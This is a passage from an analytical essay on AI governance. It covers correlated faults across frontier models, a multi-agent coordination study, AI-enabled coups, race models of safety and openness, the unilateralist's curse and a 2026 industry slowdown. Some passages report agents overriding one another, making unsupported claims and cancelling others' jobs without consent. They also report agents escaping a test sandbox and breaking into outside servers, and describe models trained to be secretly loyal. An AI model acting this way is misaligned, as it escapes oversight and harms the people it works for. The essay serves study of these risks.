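Both sides can be right, because they fear different events. Suppose ten companies each build a powerful system, and each system has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is dangerous is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

and the chance that all ten are dangerous is

0.1^10 = 0.0000000001

or one in ten billion. If there is only one system, both chances are 10 percent.

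When one dangerous system can do irreparable harm before anyone stops it, the 65 percent is what matters, and ten systems are much worse than one. When a single safe system can stop all the dangerous ones, the one in ten billion matters. There are many possibilities in between:

| Disaster follows if | Chance with ten independent systems |
|---|---|
| at least one system is dangerous | 65 percent |
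| at least two are | 26 percent |
| at least five are | 0.16 percent |
| all ten are | 1 in 10 billion |

If the safe systems can cope with one dangerous system but not two, ten systems are still riskier than one. If the safe systems only have to outnumber the dangerous ones, ten systems are about sixty times safer than one.

Restraint may also work only some of the time. Let r be the chance that the other systems stop any particular dangerous one. The chance of a disaster is then

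1 − (1 − 0.1 × (1 − r))^10

which falls to 10 percent, the risk from a single system, when r is about 0.9. So ten systems are safer than one only if the others stop a dangerous system about nine times in ten. With a hundred systems, they would have to succeed about 99 times in a hundred. Altman's comparison with human society offers some hope of this, since adding people also adds people who can respond, but the restraint has to improve as fast as the number of dangers grows.

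The calculation holds the 10 percent fixed, although competition among ten companies could change how carefully each one works. It also makes the big assumption that the ten chances are independent.

### Faults that systems share

Suppose a single fault could make all ten systems dangerous at once, while other faults affect each system independently. Each system's overall chance of being dangerous is still 10 percent.

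| Chance of a fault in all ten | At least one is dangerous | All ten are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 percent | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 percent | 62 percent | 1 in 100 |
| 5 percent | 45 percent | 1 in 20 |
| 10 percent (every fault is shared) | 10 percent | 1 in 10 |

A 1 percent chance of a shared fault makes it 100 million times more likely that all ten systems are dangerous, but barely lowers the chance that at least one is. If every fault is shared, ten systems carry the same risk as one.

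Frontier companies' models could easily share faults. The companies mostly use the transformer design, train on much the same public text and tune their models with similar methods, and researchers carry ideas from one company to another. Zuckerberg writes that companies copy innovations within months. Distillation could also pass one model's mistakes to another. Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* that Meta built its small Muse Glimmer models by distilling the larger Muse Spark. Zuckerberg wants companies' models to have different values so that they can check each other, but he also wants American policy to protect distillation, which probably makes models more alike.

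Nobody knows how many of the dangerous faults are shared. Models from different developers behave differently in some ways that matter, so treating ten companies' systems as a single system would be too pessimistic. But the one-in-ten-billion figure is useless as an estimate of real risk.

Publication has mixed effects on whether AI systems would restrain one another. If one company publishes a training method with a hidden flaw and nine others adopt it, all ten companies' systems will have the flaw. But outsiders can study a published method, and if they find the flaw, every company can correct it. Secrecy may keep methods more varied, although companies working separately often arrive at the same ideas, good and bad.

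### Many developers, many models and many copies

People who want "many AIs" often don't say whether they mean many developers, many models or many copies of one model. Ten companies that each train their own model divide control among ten owners, and their models are the least likely to share faults. Ten models from one company have a single owner and may have much in common. For example, Muse Spark Open and Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.3 share a base model, so a fault that arose before their later training could appear in both.

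A billion copies of one hosted model have one owner and the same faults. If the weights are open, each copy can have a different owner. This protects people against a company that abuses its control, but does little about faults already in the downloaded weights.

Zuckerberg promises billions of people a personal agent from Meta. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* objects that "access is not power", because an agent supplied by one of the world's largest platforms doesn't give its user control over AI. Zuckerberg offers some safeguards, including a private mode in which Meta could not see users' information. Meta's independent directors would also approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. These safeguards limit what Meta can read and release, but Meta would still decide how to train everyone's agent. Zuckerberg's argument for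 several frontier companies and open weights is a stronger case for dispersing power.

### An experiment with agents that serve different people

Even systems with different owners and different faults must act together to restrain a dangerous one. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested how well AI agents coordinate when each serves a different person. Its 77 scenarios covered four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers trying to get code accepted before a deadline, patients needing urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups ordering food or booking travel. Nobody could have everything they wanted, but useful compromises were available.

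In each scenario the researchers compared a single agent that served everybody, called a coordinator, with a team in which each person had an agent. The agents could exchange messages in only some of the teams. The researchers usually ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario and used up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba. The table gives the results for two Claude models, and the agents in its teams could exchange messages.

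| Setting and measure | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code before a deadline, share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the group orders and bookings, one person made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

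One reason for failure, inactivity, bears directly on mutual restraint. In the computing setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen, or from about 2.6 active agents per team to 1.6. For one of OpenAI's models, the number of active agents rose only from 3.3 to 4. If agents watching for a dangerous system behaved like this, adding more of them would bring little extra protection.

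Messages often arrived too late to matter. In the group orders, the agent placing the order had been sent the request in at least 94 percent of cases, but had it in view when it acted in only 47 to 67 percent. Agents also overrode each other's choices in most of these runs, and Claude agents made unsupported claims about people in more than half of them. A warning about a dangerous system would be of limited use if the agents receiving it had already acted or had reason to doubt it.

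The models did differ in how often they interfered with other agents' work. OpenAI's and Alibaba's agents stopped or shrank other agents' computing jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run on average, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually achieved more in total, so a group can do well on average while some of its members lose out.

Paliskara and colleagues found ways to improve the teams. Stricter instructions at the clinic raised success to 95 percent for Opus 5 and 92 percent for Sonnet 5, both above the coordinators' rate. In the computing setting, adding a lead agent helped teams of every size. In the group orders, blocking the final order until the agent had read its messages made 73 percent of Opus 5's failed runs succeed, compared with 46 percent when the researchers only reran them. So separate agents can work together well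 under rules that suit the task. But somebody had to write those rules or appoint the lead, and nobody has that authority over rival companies and hostile governments.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about Altman's and Zuckerberg's proposals. Every agent in a team ran on the same model, so the experiment tested agents serving separate users, not agents from separate developers. No agent was trying to seize power, and none was assigned to stop one that was. The coordinator knew everyone's requests and had no interests of its own, but critics of centralised AI doubt that a real coordinator would be like this. Claude models judged which interference lacked consent and which claims were unsupported, and the researchers did not check those judgements against people's.

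### What a few could do with sole control

Poor coordination would be a stronger argument for centralising AI if the people in control could be trusted with it. Alexander was not very worried about them in 2015. He pointed out that Apple and Google had outcompeted Microsoft even after Windows had become necessary for almost all computing. If an AI company became a quarter as powerful as the American government, he expected the government to act. Even Google taking over the world seemed to him a far smaller evil than the likely destruction of humanity.

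The government might not be a neutral referee, however. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. Taking over a country today requires help from many people, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI that could do their work would remove this obstacle. A head of government might deploy military systems that obey only him. A company's leaders might train models to be secretly loyal to them and sell those models to the government, or keep for themselves an AI far better than anyone else's at strategy and hacking.

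Having several developers helps most to prevent one group from having the best AI to itself. It could also help against secret loyalties if a government used one company's models to inspect another's. It does much less against a ruler who openly commands the army's AI, because other companies' models won't make a military drone refuse an order. Open-weight models have the same limitation, since a citizen with a capable model on a home computer is still badly outmatched by a state with data centres and weapons.

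Zuckerberg concedes that even having many developers may not be enough. He writes that an AI able to improve itself might get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity, or more. If the gain stayed with that system, and it used a share x of the world's computing, it would outweigh everyone else combined when

100x > 1 − x

which happens once x passes about 1 percent. He suggests that several companies might reach this stage at about the same time, and that companies should devote a large majority of their computing to people's own goals. But if a company gave 10 percent of its computing to the self-improving system, and only that system became 100 times more efficient, it would have about 92 percent of the company's effective intelligence. The promise would work only if people's own agents received the improvements quickly as well.

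Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a similar possibility, in which rapid progress lets the first project to build AGI determine what happens to the world next. The project could give power back by releasing its model or handing the weights to political leaders, but the choice would be its own, so openness would depend on the goodwill of the people it was supposed to restrain.

### A single Western project

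Some people have proposed merging Western work on AGI into one project, like the Manhattan Project. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) write that this would stop Western companies from racing one another, but that its effect on a race with China is unclear. A larger American lead might ease the pressure to hurry, or China might respond by speeding up.

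The effect on security is equally hard to predict. A single project would have more resources and fewer systems to protect, but it might provoke larger and earlier attacks, and the government could help several companies protect themselves without a single project. The effect on power is clearer, since a single project would have no Western rival, would leave the rest of the world with less access to advanced AI, and would be more closely tied to the US government.

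Hadshar and Davidson thought it very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad overall, but tentatively guessed that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. Their guess depends partly on how likely people are to keep control of AI. Someone who expects AI to escape its makers' control will care less about which humans built it and more about whether they had time to make it safe. But centralising might not give them that time if it made China hurry.

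An international project is a possible compromise, since several governments would share control. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively favors a coalition of democracies that includes the United States over the other feasible arrangements. It also warns that such a body would be unusual, might be bureaucratic and make worse decisions, and could still concentrate more power than well-regulated private companies would. Shared control also would not directly protect people whose governments are outside the coalition.

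A centralised project could still let outsiders check whose interests its AI served. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) suggested publishing the code that defines a system's objective while withholding the code that makes the system good at achieving it. Outsiders could then judge whether the objective represented society's values without being able to build the system. The code of today's language models contains no short, readable statement of their goals, because much of their behaviour comes from training. Outsiders looking for a hidden loyalty would need to examine the training data, the instructions to the people or programs that graded the model's answers, and the model itself.

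## How publication and the number of competitors affect caution

In Scott Alexander's race, Dr. Good could test his AI properly only if he was well ahead of Dr. Amoral. Real developers face a similar choice before anyone has built a very powerful system. The time they can spend on safety depends partly on how much they publish and how many rivals they have. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined this in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017).

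### Why Bostrom expected openness to tighten the race

Bostrom usually uses "openness" to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing algorithms and scientific ideas freely. He separately considers openness about data, safety techniques, capabilities, and an organisation's goals and governance.

He thought publishing science and code would probably speed up AI, but only modestly. He was more worried about closer competition. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more of them will be near the front when someone is about to build a superintelligent system.

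A developer in a close race can lose its lead by pausing for safety work. Bostrom imagines that the last part of this work takes six months and can begin only once the rest of the AI is finished. A team with a year's lead can do it and still come first, but a team with a two-month lead would fall behind any rival that skipped it. Six months of extra work could also use up most or all of the lead that the best closed models have over open-weight ones. A close race also discourages safety measures that make an AI less useful. Bostrom's extreme example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer far ahead of its rivals could accept the slower AI while it looked for a better method.

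Companies do sometimes stop in a close race. Fortune reported in late September 2026 that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time, after its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment. But a pause to deal with a known fault probably delays a company by much less than six months, and a company has more reason to stop after an escape than to stop and look for a danger that hasn't yet appeared.

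Bostrom also saw benefits in openness. Outsiders can correct a developer's wishful thinking, which he expected to be worse about safety than about ability because tests of ability give clearer feedback. Publishing also makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of AI for itself. People who care mainly about those alive today have a reason to want faster progress, because almost 1 percent of the population dies each year and superintelligence might greatly extend life. Bostrom's concern about tighter competition matters most to people who value future generations equally, because a catastrophe could prevent those generations from existing.

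The case against publishing also depends on timing. An idea published long before the critical stage will probably have reached everyone by then anyway, so a developer could publish early and stop later, as Ilya Sutskever proposed in 2016. But Bostrom noted that if a developer can stop publishing whenever it likes, its early openness doesn't commit it to sharing the benefits of advanced AI, and its rivals have less reason to trust it.

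### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already modelled part of this argument mathematically. Each team has an ability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

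A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's ability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a level just below s − D. Winning is therefore worth almost

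s − D

to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth

(1 − e) × s

The second team has no reason to compete if

s − D ≤ (1 − e) × s

which simplifies to

s ≤ D / e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of D / e, or 1 if D / e is greater than 1. Armstrong and his co-authors obtain the same result. This result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

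With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60 percent. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the second team could win with a safety level of just under 0.3, which would be worth more to that team than the 0.25 it would get if the leader won. If publication halves the lead to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 percent.

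Other kinds of openness could undo this. Halving the enmity to 0.25 would bring the risk back to 60 percent. Published safety research would have the same effect if it halved the speed a team gives up for each unit of safety, because the leader could then have twice as much safety for the same loss of speed. The table lists each kind of openness with Bostrom's assessment of it and the part of the model it seems most likely to change.

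| What developers make public | Bostrom's assessment | Likely change in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Science, source code and data | Tightens competition, but costs less while advanced AI is far off | Smaller lead |
| Safety techniques | Good, if they reveal little else | Safety costs less speed |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed | Teams know more about one another's ability |
| Goals, plans and governance | Generally welcome | Lower enmity |

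### More teams and more information

Armstrong and his co-authors draw each team's ability at random from the range between 0 and µ. The abilities of n teams divide this range into n + 1 stretches with the same average length, and the lead is the stretch between the top two. The expected lead is therefore

µ / (n + 1)

so it shrinks as teams join. The risk also depends on what the teams know, and the paper gives formulas for three situations. With µ at 0.6 and enmity at 0.5, they produce these figures:

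| Teams | Expected lead | Risk if all abilities are public | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if no team knows any ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 60% | 73% | 40% |
| 5 | 0.10 | 80% | 83% | 76% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 89% | 90% | 88% |

Going from two teams to five is as harmful here as publication that halves the lead. Publication could both shrink the lead and add teams, since a method that helps the second team catch up may also let a sixth team enter.

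The paper's surprising claim is that information tends to make the race more dangerous. The teams are safest when none of them knows any team's ability, even its own, because a team that can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race is reluctant to try it. But in the table, making all abilities public is safer than letting each team know only its own. This reverses when ability matters much more than cutting corners. With two teams, µ at 4 and enmity at 1, the risk is zero if no abilities are known, 8 percent if each team knows only its own, and 23 percent if all abilities are public. A team that knows only its own ability takes risks when it is weak, and a weak team seldom wins. When all abilities are public, even a very strong team takes risks if a rival is close behind.

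In 2013 Armstrong and his co-authors thought AI developers had almost no information, because nobody could tell how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Frontier companies now have more, because they can compare released models on dozens of benchmarks, though they know less about one another's unreleased models. METR's report on how fast Anthropic was improving its models gave rivals this kind of information without revealing a method. In Armstrong's model, such information could lead a rival that is far behind to give up, or a close one to take more risks.

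### Testing the assumptions

The formula D / e assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their model of two states, the chance that one of them wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × k))

where k is its lead in score after subtracting safety, exp is the exponential function, and m is what they call decisiveness. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, 77 percent if m is 6, and 98 percent if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches D / e, so the earlier model is a special case of this one.

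Luck generally makes the race safer because it makes cutting corners less likely to change who wins. It also affects whether rivals should know each other's abilities. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9, making abilities public was safer than keeping them private when decisiveness (m) was below about 6, and more dangerous above that. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in early research and high near the end, when developers know what works. OpenAI's accurate forecast of GPT-4's prediction error suggests that some parts of AI development have become predictable. But a forecast of one model's error is little help in predicting who will build a superintelligent system first.

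Two cases from the Cold War illustrate the theory. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles in a hurry, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's four. Accurate information might have prevented some of that race. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, gave public proof of a close rival's success, which made the Americans speed up their own satellite programme. These examples help explain the model, but they don't test it, because other theories could explain the same events.

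Also, in the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues changed the model so that the loser's carelessness could cause one too, both sides took less care, because each gained less from its own precautions. This version fits AI better, since several companies run powerful systems at the same time. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers even though no one had won a race to superintelligence.

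Whether a larger lead is safer depends on the model. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a moderately hostile laggard holds back a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a 2021 version of this work in which a larger gap increases the risk when enmity is high. One plausible reason is that a laggard far behind has little chance of winning unless it gambles. If so, a company that keeps its methods secret to protect a large lead could make its most hostile rival more reckless.

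A commenter in *ai arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion, raised the more practical objection that developers need some safety for their AI to work in the real world at all. No company had to sacrifice performance to adopt reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance. The model exaggerates the danger where safety and usefulness go together. It is more relevant to precautions that customers never notice, such as months of testing for a rare but catastrophic fault.

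The 60 and 80 percent risks are therefore illustrations, not forecasts. The most believable part of the model is that a developer with a rival close behind has less time for precautions that delay its work. How much publication adds to this pressure depends on how soon the rival would have caught up without it.

### The unilateralist's curse

Developers can also take too many risks even when all of them want to do good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider cases in which any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. Each member decides separately whether the step would do more good than harm. Since their estimates differ, the most optimistic member may take the step even if all the others expect it to do more harm than good.

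Suppose that releasing a certain model's weights would be harmful, and that each of N developers able to release such a model has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each developer has a 5 percent chance of making the mistake, the chance that at least one of ten makes it is about 40 percent. The same arithmetic applies to ten independently dangerous systems, but here the danger comes from a person's judgement.

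The harm matters most when nobody can reverse the decision, as with published methods and open weights. Two students released a full-size copy of GPT-2 before OpenAI released the original. No serious harm followed, so their judgement may have been better than OpenAI's, but they still made the decision for everyone.

Real developers read the same research and may use the same safety tests, so their mistakes are not fully independent. If all ten always reached the same verdict, the risk would stay at 5 percent. Sharing evidence before a release could also let one developer correct another's mistake, but developers are sometimes afraid to publish that evidence.

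Bostrom and colleagues suggest that developers who can't consult each other should demand a larger expected benefit before they act. In one of their examples, the value of an action varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and so do the errors in people's estimates. If two people can act, each should do so only if they estimate a benefit above about 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to about 1. A majority vote works better where it is possible. If ten developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a release safe, the chance that six or more do so is about three in a million. American biologists made a similar collective decision in 1974, when they stopped research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until scientists could agree on safety guidelines at a conference at Asilomar the following February.

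#### When caution suppresses useful work

Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite problem. If ten companies must all approve publishing a useful safety finding, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly objecting, the finding has about a 40 percent chance of staying secret. Bostrom and colleagues compare such cases to the veto held by each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council.

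Having many developers who can act alone makes it less likely that a useful discovery will wrongly stay secret. Suppose a company that makes a useful discovery has a 20 percent chance of wrongly keeping it secret. If only one company makes the discovery, the public misses out 20 percent of the time. If ten companies make it independently, all ten keep it secret only about once in ten million times. More developers therefore make both harmful and useful work more likely to come out. Caution makes more sense for a release that nobody can take back than for a paper that could appear six months later with little loss.

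*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, defends people who act alone. Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. They reply that people may remember successful rebels better than harmful ones, and that earlier societies may have discouraged independent action too strongly. They also suggest that such a hypothetical vote could include people without access. This matters at AI companies, where a worried researcher who went along with most colleagues might never warn the public.

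### Whether a few companies can agree to slow down

A vote or a joint pause should be easier to arrange among a few companies than among many. If each company has an independent 90 percent chance of keeping a promise to slow down, the chance that all of them keep it is 73 percent with three companies and 35 percent with ten. The leader also loses less in a joint pause than it would by stopping alone, because its advantage over the others stays the same.

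Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such cooperation on 12 September 2026 in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Altman also matched Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

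Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would if they were competing, and that this reduces the value of subscriptions (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). The suit relies largely on the public statements of 12 September. It also cites a July statement in which senior staff at several companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

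The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, but they object to collective restraint, which they call a "shortcut". If the race model is even roughly right, though, slowing down alone is the kind of restraint that is hardest for a company in a close race to sustain. The plaintiffs still have to show that the companies made an agreement, and several executives praising the same essay is weaker evidence of one than a shared model release schedule would be.

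Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that companies could begin without waiting for an exemption or new legislation. A waiver would protect companies only in the United States, and Constantin pointed out that there was nobody in Europe to ask for one. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy".

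Others doubted that the companies deserved an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse and proposed structured safety talks instead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure could cause a race to the bottom, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to go public. A company in that position gains from a freeze that keeps its rivals behind, even if its fear is sincere. Sharing safety tests and incident reports would be easier to defend than agreeing on release dates, because it wouldn't limit what any company sells.

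An agreement among four American companies also wouldn't bind Meta or the Chinese developers. If the best open-weight models are six months behind, a year's pause would give their developers time to overtake the four companies unless they stopped too. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain that might persuade them to stop. The leader shares some discoveries, and the laggard promises not to pursue a risky technology. A leader that has already published all its discoveries couldn't offer this bargain. When the rewards for being ahead are high, the bargain holds only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

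Each side would also need to know whether the other was keeping its promise. Information about a rival's progress can make an uncontrolled race more dangerous, but companies need it to enforce a pause. Assessors inside the companies could check training runs and report only whether each company had complied, so rivals wouldn't learn each other's methods.
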